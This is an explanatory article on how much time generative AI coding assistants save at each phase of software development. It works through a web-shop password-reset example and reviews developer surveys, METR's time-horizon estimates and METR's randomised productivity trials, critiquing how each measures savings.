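# Where generative AI coding assistants save developers time across the software development lifecycle, and where they do not

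## The phases of software work and the assistants used in them

Generative AI coding assistants are tools that write, change or explain software. They run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text and code to continue a given text. Developers use them as chatbots, as autocomplete in the editor and, since 2025, as agents that carry out a whole task. The time they save depends heavily on the task. Developers report the largest savings on documentation and boilerplate (standard code that varies little between programs), and much smaller savings on planning and working out what the software has to do.

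Writing code is only one phase of the software development lifecycle, which runs from planning and requirements through design, coding, testing and release to maintenance. Even a small feature goes through every phase.

### One feature, from request to repair

At a hypothetical web shop, customers can't reset a forgotten password, so they write to the support desk. In the planning phase, a product manager, who decides what the team builds next, counts the messages and moves a password reset ahead of two other features.

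Requirements analysis means finding out, writing down and agreeing on what the software must do. The product manager, a developer and someone from security must settle details such as how long the link in the email stays valid and what the page shows if nobody has registered the address. If the page revealed that an address wasn't registered, an attacker could learn who is a customer. They write what they agree on in an issue, a description of the task in the team's tracking system. In the design phase, a senior developer chooses where to store the secret codes that go into the links and decides that each code will work only once.

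Next, a developer writes the code, most of which is boilerplate, such as a form, a database table and an email template. The delicate part is the few dozen lines that check the reset code and change the password. From time to time the developer makes a commit, which records a set of related changes with a short description. For testing, the developer adds unit tests, small automatic checks that one piece of code behaves as intended, for instance that an expired link no longer works.

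The developer then opens a pull request, a set of code changes that others review before it joins the main program. A colleague reads it and notices that a thief who has already logged in stays logged in after the reset. The developer fixes that, the colleague approves, and an operations engineer publishes a release, a version of the software packaged for its users. Two months later, during maintenance, customers at one large company complain that their links never work. A developer searches the logs for an afternoon and finds that the company's mail filter opens every link to scan it, which uses up the code before the customer clicks.

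Real projects return to earlier phases more often than this. The reviewer's discovery, for example, was a gap in the requirements. But the order is common enough that *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) models the later part of it as a production chain, from lines of code through commits and pull requests to releases, in which each stage requires new effort in addition to the previous stage's output.

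### Three generations of assistant

The same economists sort the tools by how much of that chain a developer can hand over.

Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. In the web shop, it would offer the next few lines of the reset form, and the developer would accept them or keep typing. GitHub, the site where many developers store and share code, launched the first widely adopted version, Copilot, in June 2022. ChatGPT followed that November, and developers pasted code into it and copied answers back out until Copilot and a rival editor, Cursor, built chat into the editor in September 2023.

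Interactive agents followed in early 2025. The developer describes a task, and the agent searches the existing code, edits several files, runs the tests and revises its own changes while the developer watches, corrects and approves. Autonomous agents work on a task without supervision until it is done. GitHub introduced one on May 19, 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, as they would to a colleague, and it later delivers a draft pull request. The two kinds overlap, since products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work either way depending on how closely the developer supervises them.

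Both kinds of agent run on the same simple loop, described in *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026). The software sends the task description to the language model. If the reply contains a request to use a tool, such as opening a file, editing it or running the tests, the software carries it out, sometimes after asking the developer's permission. It then adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, so the result of a failed test becomes part of the next input. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as complete. This can take a while, and the agent often runs in the background while the developer does something else.

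Software projects adopted coding agents quickly. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces that agents leave, such as configuration files and co-author lines, and estimated that 22 to 29 percent of the projects had adopted an agent by February 2026.

In the scheme of Demirer and colleagues, autocomplete helps only with lines of code. Interactive agents produce code and edit whole files under the developer's supervision, and they also help prepare commits and pull requests, for instance by summarising the changes. Autonomous agents produce everything up to and including the pull request. None of the three handles the release. The scheme omits the phases before coding, though the economists suggest that design would work the same way, with an assistant generating candidate designs and a person still having to judge and choose among them.

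### What agents can do in late 2026

The best-known measure is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed with a stated reliability, usually 50 percent. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the horizon at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for its successor Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

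The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent runs or how many hours anyone saves. It also comes mostly from tasks that a computer can grade. The models did much worse on the tasks requiring judgment that METR added in its November update. They had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, tested six models on the group's own work tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met its standard for an employee.

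OpenAI's estimates from its own research work fall somewhere in between. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents working without human help completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates also varied greatly by the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

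*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with task lengths inferred from benchmark scores. At 80 percent reliability, the inferred lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure. The conversion from scores to hours is rough, so the exact ratio deserves little weight, but rounding is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Benchmarks favour well-defined tasks with a clear pass or fail.

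This suggests that an agent could plausibly take the web shop's password reset from a well-written issue to a pull request on its own. Someone would still have to write the issue well and notice that a thief who is already logged in might stay logged in after the reset.

### Where developers' time goes

How much that is worth depends on how much of the work is coding, and the published figures seem to conflict sharply. Based on surveys of developer teams at companies that sell software as an online service, the consultancy Bain (2025) estimates that writing and testing code takes about 25 to 35 percent of the time from first idea to product launch. The market research firm IDC put "application development" at 16 percent in a 2024 survey. Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, asked developers at the business-software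 company SAP to estimate their hours in a regular week. Among the 21 who answered, writing code took 29 percent, meetings 17, debugging 14 and running tests 10. In *Time Warp* (2025), a survey of developers at Microsoft, coding took about 11 percent and meetings 12.

The figures differ partly because they are shares of different totals. Bain's is a share of the elapsed time on a product's path to launch, meaning the time from start to finish, including waiting. The SAP and Microsoft figures are shares of working time, the hours that people spend on tasks. Suppose the password reset takes four weeks, or twenty working days, from the product manager's decision to the release, and the developer spends three of those days coding and testing it. Coding and testing then take up 15 percent of the working days in that period but nearly all the time the developer spent on the feature.

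The categories a survey offers also affect the shares it reports. IDC asked what percentage of a typical month went to each of eight kinds of work. The breakdown in Danshyna (2025), *Developers spend only 16% of their working time on coding*, adds up to exactly 100 percent but has no entry for meetings or debugging, so respondents must have counted those hours under other categories or left them out. Another category combines tests with requirements, so some of what Bain counts as coding and testing falls outside IDC's 16 percent. The Microsoft developers had a much more detailed list, with entries even for mentoring and setting up dashboards, and dividing work into more categories makes each share smaller.

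The results also depend on who answers. The SAP developers were volunteers from two sites in California, and the study required Java experience, so they probably coded a lot.

Two other widely repeated figures add little. Atlassian (2025), which makes tools for software teams, also states that developers spend 16 percent of their time coding, but it mentions this in passing and doesn't tie it to a survey question, so it may be repeating IDC's figure. In *Amazon says developers spend ‘just one hour per day’ on actual coding*, Lake (2024) reports Amazon's claim, which is about 12 percent of an eight-hour day. Danshyna notes that Amazon offered no evidence for it and was advertising its own AI agent at the time.

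Which share to use therefore depends on the question. The share of a developer's working week is the one needed to estimate how much time an assistant could save that developer, while estimating whether a feature will ship sooner requires something like Bain's figure. In both cases the share limits the total saving, and a later section calculates that limit.

### The time account of one assisted task

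Within a single task, an assistant removes some work and adds some. A simple sum keeps track of both. It is a device for thinking, not a finding from any study:

time with the assistant = specifying + idle waiting + checking + (chance of failure × cost of repair)

Specifying is the time it takes to tell the assistant what to do, including any background it needs. Idle waiting is the time the developer spends only waiting for output. Checking covers reading the result and trying it out. The last term is an average over many similar tasks. If one attempt in ten fails and fixing it takes 30 minutes, failure adds 3 minutes per task. The developer saves time if the total is less than the time the task takes by hand.

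Here are two invented cases from the web shop, with times in minutes. The first is the form and database table for the password reset. The second is the bug with the mail filter, assuming an experienced developer could find it in an hour.

| | Boilerplate | Hard bug |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 5 | 10 |
| Idle waiting | 1 | 5 |
| Checking | 8 | 20 |
| Chance of failure × repair | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 0.5 × 60 = 30 |
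| **Total with the assistant** | **17** | **65** |
| **By hand** | **40** | **60** |

The assistant cuts the time spent on the boilerplate by more than half but makes fixing the bug slightly slower. Most of the difference comes from failed attempts, which leave the developer with the full hour of work still to do. The bug also takes longer to describe, because the developer has to explain the symptoms and the log output, and longer to check, because a plausible fix for the wrong cause looks much like a real one. Hardly any of the difference comes from waiting for the assistant.

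One can also ask how often the assistant may fail before it stops being worth using. For the bug, the first three terms add up to 35 minutes, which leaves 25 minutes to spend on failures that cost 60 each. The assistant therefore pays only if it fails less than about 42 percent of the time. The boilerplate would still come out ahead with failures in 86 percent of attempts. This is why success rates like OpenAI's matter so much for some tasks and so little for others. (An agent that needed human help hasn't necessarily failed outright, of course. Sometimes a two-minute hint is the whole repair.)

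Checking is the term that people are most tempted to leave out. Robbes and colleagues summarise an observation study by Mozannar and colleagues, which found that developers spent 22 percent of their time evaluating Copilot's suggestions and 14 percent writing new code. Skipping the check on the bug would reduce the total to 45 minutes if the chance of failure and the time needed to repair it stayed the same, but both would increase. A wrong fix that nobody catches goes out with the release, and the repair then includes another round of complaints and another afternoon in the logs, quite possibly for a different developer.

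Working time and elapsed time can differ when a developer has to wait for an assistant. One of the SAP developers complained that the model often took too long to answer for simple tasks, and a wait of half a minute is hard to use for anything else. A longer run in the background leaves time for other work. If the developer answers email while the agent looks for the bug, the five idle minutes no longer count as working time, and the total drops to 60 minutes, which is a tie. The bug may still take longer to fix in elapsed time, because the agent's answer goes unused until the developer comes back to it.

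Researchers at OpenAI often keep several agent sessions going at once, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). This can fill nearly all the time they would otherwise spend waiting, but a person still has to check each result. In Demirer and colleagues' model, when an agent's output needs review, the usable output is the smaller of what the agent produces and what people have time to review. For example, a developer who runs five agents but has time to check the work of only two gets the usable output of two.

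## What developers say they save, phase by phase

Most of the evidence on time savings across the lifecycle comes from surveys in which developers estimate how much time an assistant saves them, because few teams time how long they spend specifying, waiting, checking and repairing. These estimates can differ a lot from the actual savings.

For *The State of Generative AI in Software Development*, Gurgul, Gubela and Lessmann (2026) surveyed 65 people between December 31, 2025 and January 19, 2026 about individual tasks as well as whole phases. They recruited people through professional and academic networks, and those people passed the survey on, a method called snowball sampling. Most respondents came from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The group was fairly young, and only ten respondents had more than ten years of experience. It included 30 professional developers, one team lead and four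 product owners, whose role resembles that of the web shop's product manager. Students and interns could also take part.

This sample of 65 developers is small and doesn't represent developers in general. Even if the researchers had picked them at random, a result of 50 percent could easily be off by 12 percentage points in either direction.

About 79 percent of the respondents used AI at least once a day, mostly through a chatbot. ChatGPT was the most common tool, used by 77 percent, followed by Google's Gemini at 52 percent and GitHub Copilot at 48 percent. About 17 percent used other tools, which may have included agents such as Claude Code. The results therefore mostly describe people who paste code into a chat window or accept suggestions in an editor, rather than those who hand whole tasks to an agent.

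### Savings by task

For six common tasks, the respondents estimated how long each takes with AI as a percentage of the time it takes without AI. An answer of 25 percent means that AI saves three quarters of the time.

| Task | Reported effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Boilerplate | 72 percent of respondents at least halved the time |
| Documentation | 69 percent at least halved the time |
| New code | The largest group, 37 percent, saved about a quarter of the time |
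| Unit tests | Substantial savings, but 28 percent couldn't judge |
| Unfamiliar or legacy code | 29 percent saved more than three quarters of the time, 11 percent saved nothing |
| Debugging | The smallest savings; 6 percent needed more time |

Developers' answers differ widely between boilerplate and new code, although both are coding. In the web shop's time account, the assistant more than halved the work on the boilerplate, so the developer would have been among the 72 percent. The code that checks the reset link is closer to new code, for which developers most often reported a much smaller saving.

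The result for unit tests is easy to underrate because the total includes 18 people (28 percent) who couldn't judge. Presumably they rarely write such tests. Even if all the other 47 respondents had reported halving the time, the share would have been 72 percent, the same as for boilerplate. A lower figure for tests could just mean that fewer respondents write them.

Opinions split most on legacy code, which is old code that is still in use. Respondents may have had very different work in mind, since asking a chatbot to explain one function is much easier than working out how a hundred files fit together. Debugging came last, but only four respondents (6 percent) thought AI made it slower.

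### Usefulness by phase

Gurgul and colleagues also asked in which phases AI was most useful. Respondents could choose several, and chose between two and three on average. The head counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| Phase | Share of respondents | People out of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Design and implementation | 85% | 55 |
| Operation and maintenance | 75% | 49 |
| Requirements analysis | 43% | 28 |
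| Testing and integration | 37% | 24 |
| Planning | 18% | 12 |

This table shows how many respondents reported saving time in each phase, so it can't be used to rank the phases by the amount of time saved. Suppose AI saved all 65 respondents five minutes a week on maintenance and saved 12 of them a full eight-hour day each week on planning. If everyone chose all the phases in which they saved time, maintenance would score 100 percent and planning 18 percent, even though the planning savings would total 96 hours a week and the maintenance savings less than six.

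The high score for maintenance also seems inconsistent with the task results, because debugging is a large part of maintenance and showed the smallest savings. Respondents may have been thinking of documentation, which the researchers also count as maintenance, or of understanding old code, which developers often have to do before they can repair it.

Design and implementation share one category, so we can't tell from the 85 percent whether AI helps with design. Someone who used a chatbot only to write code would have chosen the same category as someone who used it only to compare ways of storing the reset codes.

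The paper is least consistent about testing. In the abstract, Gurgul and colleagues name it among the areas where AI has the greatest impact, but in the conclusion they list it among those with considerably lower gains. Their survey respondents ranked it second to last, four people behind requirements analysis. The more favourable assessment seems to come from their literature review of 63 publications. The survey may understate how much AI helps with testing, however, because developers who write unit tests while coding could count them as implementation.

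The researchers also considered whether planning scored low only because many respondents were junior developers. They did not think so, because none of the product owners and only 5 percent of the respondents with more than ten years of experience saw an effect on planning. Neither argument is convincing. Only ten respondents had that much experience, and 5 percent of ten is not a whole number, so the figure must be wrong or refer to some other group. There were only four product owners, too few for a result of zero to mean much. If each of them had the same 18 percent chance of choosing planning as everyone else, all four would still leave it out about 45 percent of the time.

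One claim in the literature review needs even more caution. Gurgul and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Collante and colleagues for productivity gains of about 60 percent in code optimisation, 26 percent in bug fixing and 12 percent in documentation. These figures add up to 98 percent, as shares of a whole would, so they are probably the shares of cases in which developers used a language model for each purpose, rather than time saved. A gain of only 12 percent for documentation would also be hard to reconcile with the survey, where 69 percent of respondents reported at least halving the time.

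### Where other surveys agree

Looi (2026), in *Developer Perceptions and Adoption in AI-Assisted Software Development*, compared the hours saved on coding and on testing. The survey ran in October and November 2025 among 147 professional developers, whom Looi reached by email and social media. Sixty percent reported saving more than three hours on coding, and 48 percent reported the same for testing. (The results table gives no period for these hours, so the comparison is more useful than the amounts.)

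Testing trails coding here too, but by 12 points, compared with 48 in the Berlin survey. On a six-point scale of answer brackets, the median is 4 for coding and 2 for testing. Looi describes the coding median as twice the testing median, but bracket 4 doesn't stand for twice as many hours as bracket 2.

Some of the remaining gap probably reflects how often people use the tools. While 67 percent of the developers used AI for coding "often" or "always", only 43 percent did so for testing, and those who used it more frequently tended to report larger savings in both. Hours saved also depend on how long the work takes to begin with. The SAP developers described earlier spent almost three times as long writing code as running tests, so an assistant that cut both by the same proportion would save almost three times as many hours on coding. Looi's result is therefore compatible with AI speeding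 up testing as much as coding.

A larger and more international survey separates design from coding. For *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025. The 162 who used AI described in their own words what they used it for, and the researchers sorted the answers into the phases defined by an international standard. The table shows their results beside those of the other two surveys. Each column measures something different, so only the order within a column is comparable.

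| Kind of work | Found AI most useful here (Gurgul and colleagues) | Used AI for this (Giray and colleagues) | Saved more than three hours (Looi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 85% (with design) | 71% | 60% |
| Maintenance | 75% | 22% | – |
| Requirements | 43% | 15% | – |
| Testing | 37% | 24% (with code review) | 48% |
| Planning | 18% | 6% | – |
| Design | counted with coding | 6% | – |

Coding ranks first in every column, and planning ranks at or near the bottom wherever researchers included it. The middle of the ranking is much less certain. Maintenance is far ahead of testing in the Berlin survey but slightly behind it in the international one. Testing and requirements analysis also switch order between the two surveys, but so few people separate them in Berlin that their order there deserves little weight.

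The 6 percent for design suggests that coding accounts for most of the 85 percent in the Berlin survey's combined category. But it doesn't show that AI is useless for design, because Giray and colleagues' respondents named only about two uses each and probably left out many occasional ones. People also remember more when they can tick items on a list, which may partly explain why the Berlin survey's percentages are so much higher.

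The international sample also helps with planning, for which the Berlin survey had few suitable respondents. Project and team managers were the largest group in the international sample, at 59 of 204, and had an average of 14 years of experience. The figure for AI use in planning was still only 6 percent, so a shortage of people who plan is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, this figure measures use rather than time saved, and someone who rarely uses AI for planning could still save a lot of time when they do.

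Giray and colleagues asked only one general question about savings: how long does an activity that used to take eight hours take now? Among the AI users, 43 percent said four hours, the most common answer, and 27 percent said two. Taken at face value, the answers imply an average saving of just under half. Most respondents had named coding among their uses, so this is mainly an estimate for coding, and it is much higher than the Berlin respondents' most common answer for new code. It also rests largely on impressions, since 58 percent of the 115 people who answered a question about measurement said they used no objective metric for size, productivity or quality.

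Executives report smaller gains. Boston Consulting Group's *State of GenAI across SDLC* (2025) surveyed about 500 technology executives in November 2025, all at companies with more than 50 engineers that used paid AI tools or planned to. They were asked how much AI had improved productivity among active users, defined as people who use an AI tool at least 20 times a day. The largest group, 40 percent, put the improvement between 11 and 20 percent, and 32 percent put it above 20 percent. In January 2025, only 22 percent had reported an improvement above 20 percent, but the firm had surveyed just 100 executives and asked about the whole organisation rather than active users. Companies where only some people use AI heavily would report smaller gains for the whole organisation, so the change in wording may explain part of the increase.

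Boston Consulting Group counted the AI tools that companies had deployed for each phase, but didn't measure the time saved in each. Companies had an average of 2.8 AI tools for coding, while fewer than 5 percent had deployed one for testing. This fits the high rank of coding, but it's weak evidence that AI helps little with tests, because developers can ask a coding assistant for unit tests without using a separate testing tool.

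Several other large surveys add little on savings by task. In SlashData's *AI in the Developer Workflow*, code generation was the most common use of AI assistants, at 49 percent of users, but this again measures use rather than time saved. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that developers would like to hand over mundane tasks and keep control of creative and complex ones. That preference matches the high score for boilerplate but doesn't show that handing over those tasks saves time.

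The headline results of Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which drew 30,903 responses, concern use and trust, but they may help explain why the savings differ between tasks. When asked how far they trust AI output at work, 48 percent of respondents said they trust it when they can easily verify it, 16 percent trusted it only for low-risk work, and 7 percent trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. Developers can check on the screen whether a form appears correctly, but they may have nothing to check a list of requirements against except the opinions of the people who need the software.

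### Atlassian's fall from 68 percent to 26

In other surveys, developers give one total for the time they save in a week. In the best-known example, Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025), 68 percent of developers reported that AI saved them more than ten hours a week. In March 2025, a research firm working for Atlassian surveyed 3,500 people in six countries, half of them managers.

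The distribution of answers makes the figure hard to believe. Only 1 percent of respondents reported saving less than four hours, while 22 percent reported more than 20, over half of a normal working week. Even if every respondent had saved only the minimum in their bracket, the average would be about 11 hours, nearly as long as the SAP developers said they spent writing code. Some respondents may have counted how long the assistant's output would have taken by hand, including work they would otherwise never have done. A script that tidies up old log files might take five hours to write by hand, but generating it doesn't free five hours if nobody had planned to write it.

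The answer options may also have pushed the figure up. People who aren't sure often choose the middle of a scale, and 46 percent chose the middle of the five brackets, 11 to 20 hours. By contrast, when LeadDev, a publisher for people who manage developers, surveyed 617 engineering leaders in the same month, only 6 percent reported a significant boost in productivity from AI.

Atlassian presented the 68 percent as a large jump from 2024, but the questions weren't comparable. In 2024 it asked how helpful AI tools were for productivity, with answers ranging from "not at all" to "extremely", and didn't ask anyone to estimate hours.

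In October 2026, the share of developers who reported saving ten or more hours a week fell sharply to 26 percent, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), a Swiss news report on the same survey, gives 25 percent, a difference too small to matter.

A fall of about 42 points is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean that AI now saves less time. The sample changed to just over 1,100 professionals and about 400 leaders. The higher share of non-managers is unlikely to explain much of the fall, because managers and developers gave almost the same answers in 2025 (70 and 68 percent). A new set of answer brackets could explain much more. Inside IT doesn't give the wording of the question, so the fall shouldn't be quoted as a trend without comparing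 the two questionnaires.

Developers may also have become more realistic, or the work around the code may have grown. In the 2026 survey, 65 percent reported extra effort reviewing AI-generated code. InfoQ reports that 28 percent noticed less friction in their work than before AI, while Inside IT reports that 72 percent experienced more. Since these figures add up to 100, the 72 percent probably includes people who noticed no change.

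At the same time, 87 percent of the professionals agreed that AI helps them write and ship code faster. This finding and the low figure for weekly savings can both be true. A developer at the web shop could finish the reset form in half the time, spend the rest of the morning reviewing a colleague's generated code, and truthfully report working faster without gaining any free hours.

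## How reported savings compare with timed ones

To estimate how much time an assistant saved on a task, a developer has to guess how long the task would have taken without it. Researchers can ask developers for that guess, compare how much they got done before and after they had the assistant, or randomly assign which tasks are done with it and record the hours.

### What each kind of evidence measures

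Asking developers how much time they saved is easy and works for every phase, including planning, which leaves few records. But people may remember how tiring a task was better than how long it took, and the question is often vague. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of gain a developer might mean: on old tasks, on new tasks, or in the value of the work. The log-file script from the previous section, which nobody would have written without AI, could count as a large gain on a new task. But it did not shorten any of the old work, and tidy log files may have little value.

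METR also surveyed 349 technical workers in May 2026. Their median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, but METR saw reasons to doubt numbers that large.

Activity records, such as counts of commits or merged pull requests before and after a team adopts AI, don't depend on anyone's memory and can cover thousands of people doing their normal work. But they measure output rather than time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out that AI can raise these counts without making anyone more productive. The generated code may be longer than it needs to be, or developers may split one change, such as the web shop's password reset, into several pull requests.

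Output can rise much more than productivity. According to METR's *Notes*, Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR, who was arguing for a large effect, used standard economic assumptions to infer from this that coding agents plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

Before-and-after comparisons also mix the effect of AI with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, such as new staff or an approaching deadline. And the result depends on what one measures. The research review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites records of 22,000 developers from Faros, a company that analyses engineering data. In these records, individual developers' gains persisted, but review time and the number of bugs per developer grew several times faster.

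A randomised trial comes closest to showing how long the same work would have taken without the assistant. If a coin flip decides which tasks get the assistant, the two groups of tasks should be alike on average in every other way, so a difference in hours that is too large for chance must come from the assistant. Bias usually comes from which people and tasks enter the trial, because that is settled before the coin flip. The tasks can also be unrealistic. Some early trials, discussed in the next section, used short, made-up exercises and found coding up to 56 percent faster.

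### METR's trial of early 2025

METR ran the best-known trial on real work between February and June 2025. Newer models have long since surpassed the ones used in it, so its speed result is out of date. The trial is still useful because the researchers recorded both how much time developers believed they saved and how long their work took.

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on their own projects, to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The projects were large and mature, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code and strict standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

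Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their working time on each task, including changes after a colleague's review but not the wait for the review.

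The tasks were listed before the coin flip, so AI couldn't inflate the task count as it can inflate counts in activity records. A developer who split one task into four pull requests had still completed one task.

The developers finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They could use AI on 136 of them. As it happened, these were slightly harder than the rest: developers had expected them to take 116 minutes by hand, against 106 for the others. To correct for this, the researchers fitted an equation:

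log(actual time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 for tasks on which the developer could use AI and 0 for the rest. The forecast accounts for difficulty, so b compares tasks that looked equally hard beforehand. Because the equation uses logarithms, e^b − 1 is the proportional change in time. The estimate was 19 percent more time with AI, or a b of about 0.17. METR's confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, is 2 to 39 percent more time. A simple comparison of averages, without adjusting for the forecast, would have given 34 percent more time.

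On average, the developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced it by 20 percent. For work that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes with it, actually needed 119, and afterwards thought they had needed 80. The outside experts METR asked were even further off, with 34 economists predicting a reduction of 39 percent and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38 percent.

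The developers had a decent idea of which tasks would take long, but they misjudged the difference that AI would make. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times for AI tasks and 0.59 for the others, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

The developers also reported the hours themselves, but noting when you started and stopped a task is much easier than imagining how it would have gone otherwise. Most developers recorded their screens, and on the tasks where the researchers could compare the two, the slowdown was 25 percent according to the recordings and 24 percent according to the developers' own notes.

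### Why the work took longer

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Three of the five concern the assistant's weaknesses. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the changes Cursor generated, and one said he had wasted at least an hour on an attempt before starting again by hand. Developers reported that AI did worse in large, complicated projects. The assistant also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, for example that a strange-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it.

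The fourth explanation is that these developers were already very fast without AI. It slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best and helped them most when they had to do something new. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit, estimated that AI had saved him three hours.

Much of this fits the explanation in the first section, that checking and failed attempts can take more time than the assistant saves. In the labelled screen recordings of AI tasks, developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up generated output, and another 4 percent waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but the tasks still took longer overall.

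The fifth explanation is over-optimism. AI was optional, so developers who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. They kept using it, which suggests that they didn't notice. Some may have noticed but not minded, because the work was easier. A few said the work took less effort with AI, and 69 percent kept using Cursor after the trial. The researchers found the evidence for this too mixed to decide. The possibility still matters a great deal for surveys, because a developer who ends the day less tired could easily conclude that the work took less time.

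The researchers also found evidence against some more mundane explanations for the slowdown. Developers used AI in only 3 of the 54 labelled recordings of tasks where it wasn't allowed. Some pull requests hadn't been through review when the trial ended, so the researchers tried two extreme assumptions about the missing hours, which gave slowdowns of 14 and 23 percent.

Lack of practice is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before. Developers did not clearly improve over their first 50 hours of use, but the one developer with more than 50 hours seemed to be about 25 percent faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer told METR that they had filled in the questionnaire incorrectly by mistake and had started with more than 100 hours of experience. That developer had been slower with AI, and including them reduced the apparent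 gain to roughly zero.

We can learn little about causes from a trial of 16 developers. One finding disappeared when one person corrected a form, and the researchers warn that the trial was too small to test the explanations separately.

### How far the result applies

The setting was unfavourable to AI, partly because the developers already knew their code well. Someone who joined a project last week has far more to gain from an assistant than someone who has worked on it for five years. Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with large savings in new projects or unfamiliar code. Even among the developers in the study, about a quarter seemed to be faster with AI.

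The tasks were also smaller than usual, because METR asked developers to break up anything that would take more than two hours. The tasks didn't include reviewing other people's code or discussing designs. It's hard to say which way the task size shifted the result, since small, well-defined tasks are easier for both the assistant and an expert.

The best reason not to apply the 19 percent figure to current work is that the developers used older tools. They did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, with assistants that often needed correcting after a few edits. The best agents in late 2026 can finish some tasks that would take a person a week.

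The evidence that developers overestimated their time savings is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, tasks took 2 percent longer with AI, while developers thought it had cut the time by 20 percent, a gap of 22 percentage points.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

In August 2025, METR began a second trial to find out what newer tools had changed. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer.

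| Group | Developers | Time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result on its own rules out that AI made no difference. The commentary *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) criticizes people for quoting the 18 percent as a proven productivity boost. The figure comes from ten developers, and METR considers the whole trial's data unreliable.

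The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. A growing number refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

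An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes 100 minutes by hand:

| Kind of task | Number | Minutes by hand | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 100 | 95 |
| Well suited to AI | 4 | 100 | 40 |

If all ten tasks enter the trial, the average time with AI is 73 minutes, a saving of 27 percent. If the developer holds back the four that suit AI best, the average is 95 minutes, a saving of only 5 percent. If two developers have this same list and only one holds back those four, the trial has 16 tasks with an average of about 81 minutes, a saving of 19 percent. Assigning AI by a fair coin doesn't fix this, because the coin decides only which of the submitted tasks get AI. Adding developers who choose their tasks in the same way wouldn't help either, because it would only narrow the confidence interval around the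 wrong number.

The example assumes that developers know where AI saves the most time. If they're wrong and hold back tasks on which AI only seems to help a lot, the estimate will be less biased.

METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some didn't finish the tasks where AI wasn't allowed, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the ones that would have taken longest by hand, the times for the finished ones understate how long work takes without AI.

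Even the hours became hard to record, because some developers started an agent on one task and worked on something else until it finished. If an agent spends 40 minutes on the reset form while the developer answers customers' bug reports, those minutes arguably belong to the bug reports. Counting them towards the form as well would understate the saving, but counting only the minute it took to start the agent would overstate it if the developer kept checking on the agent.

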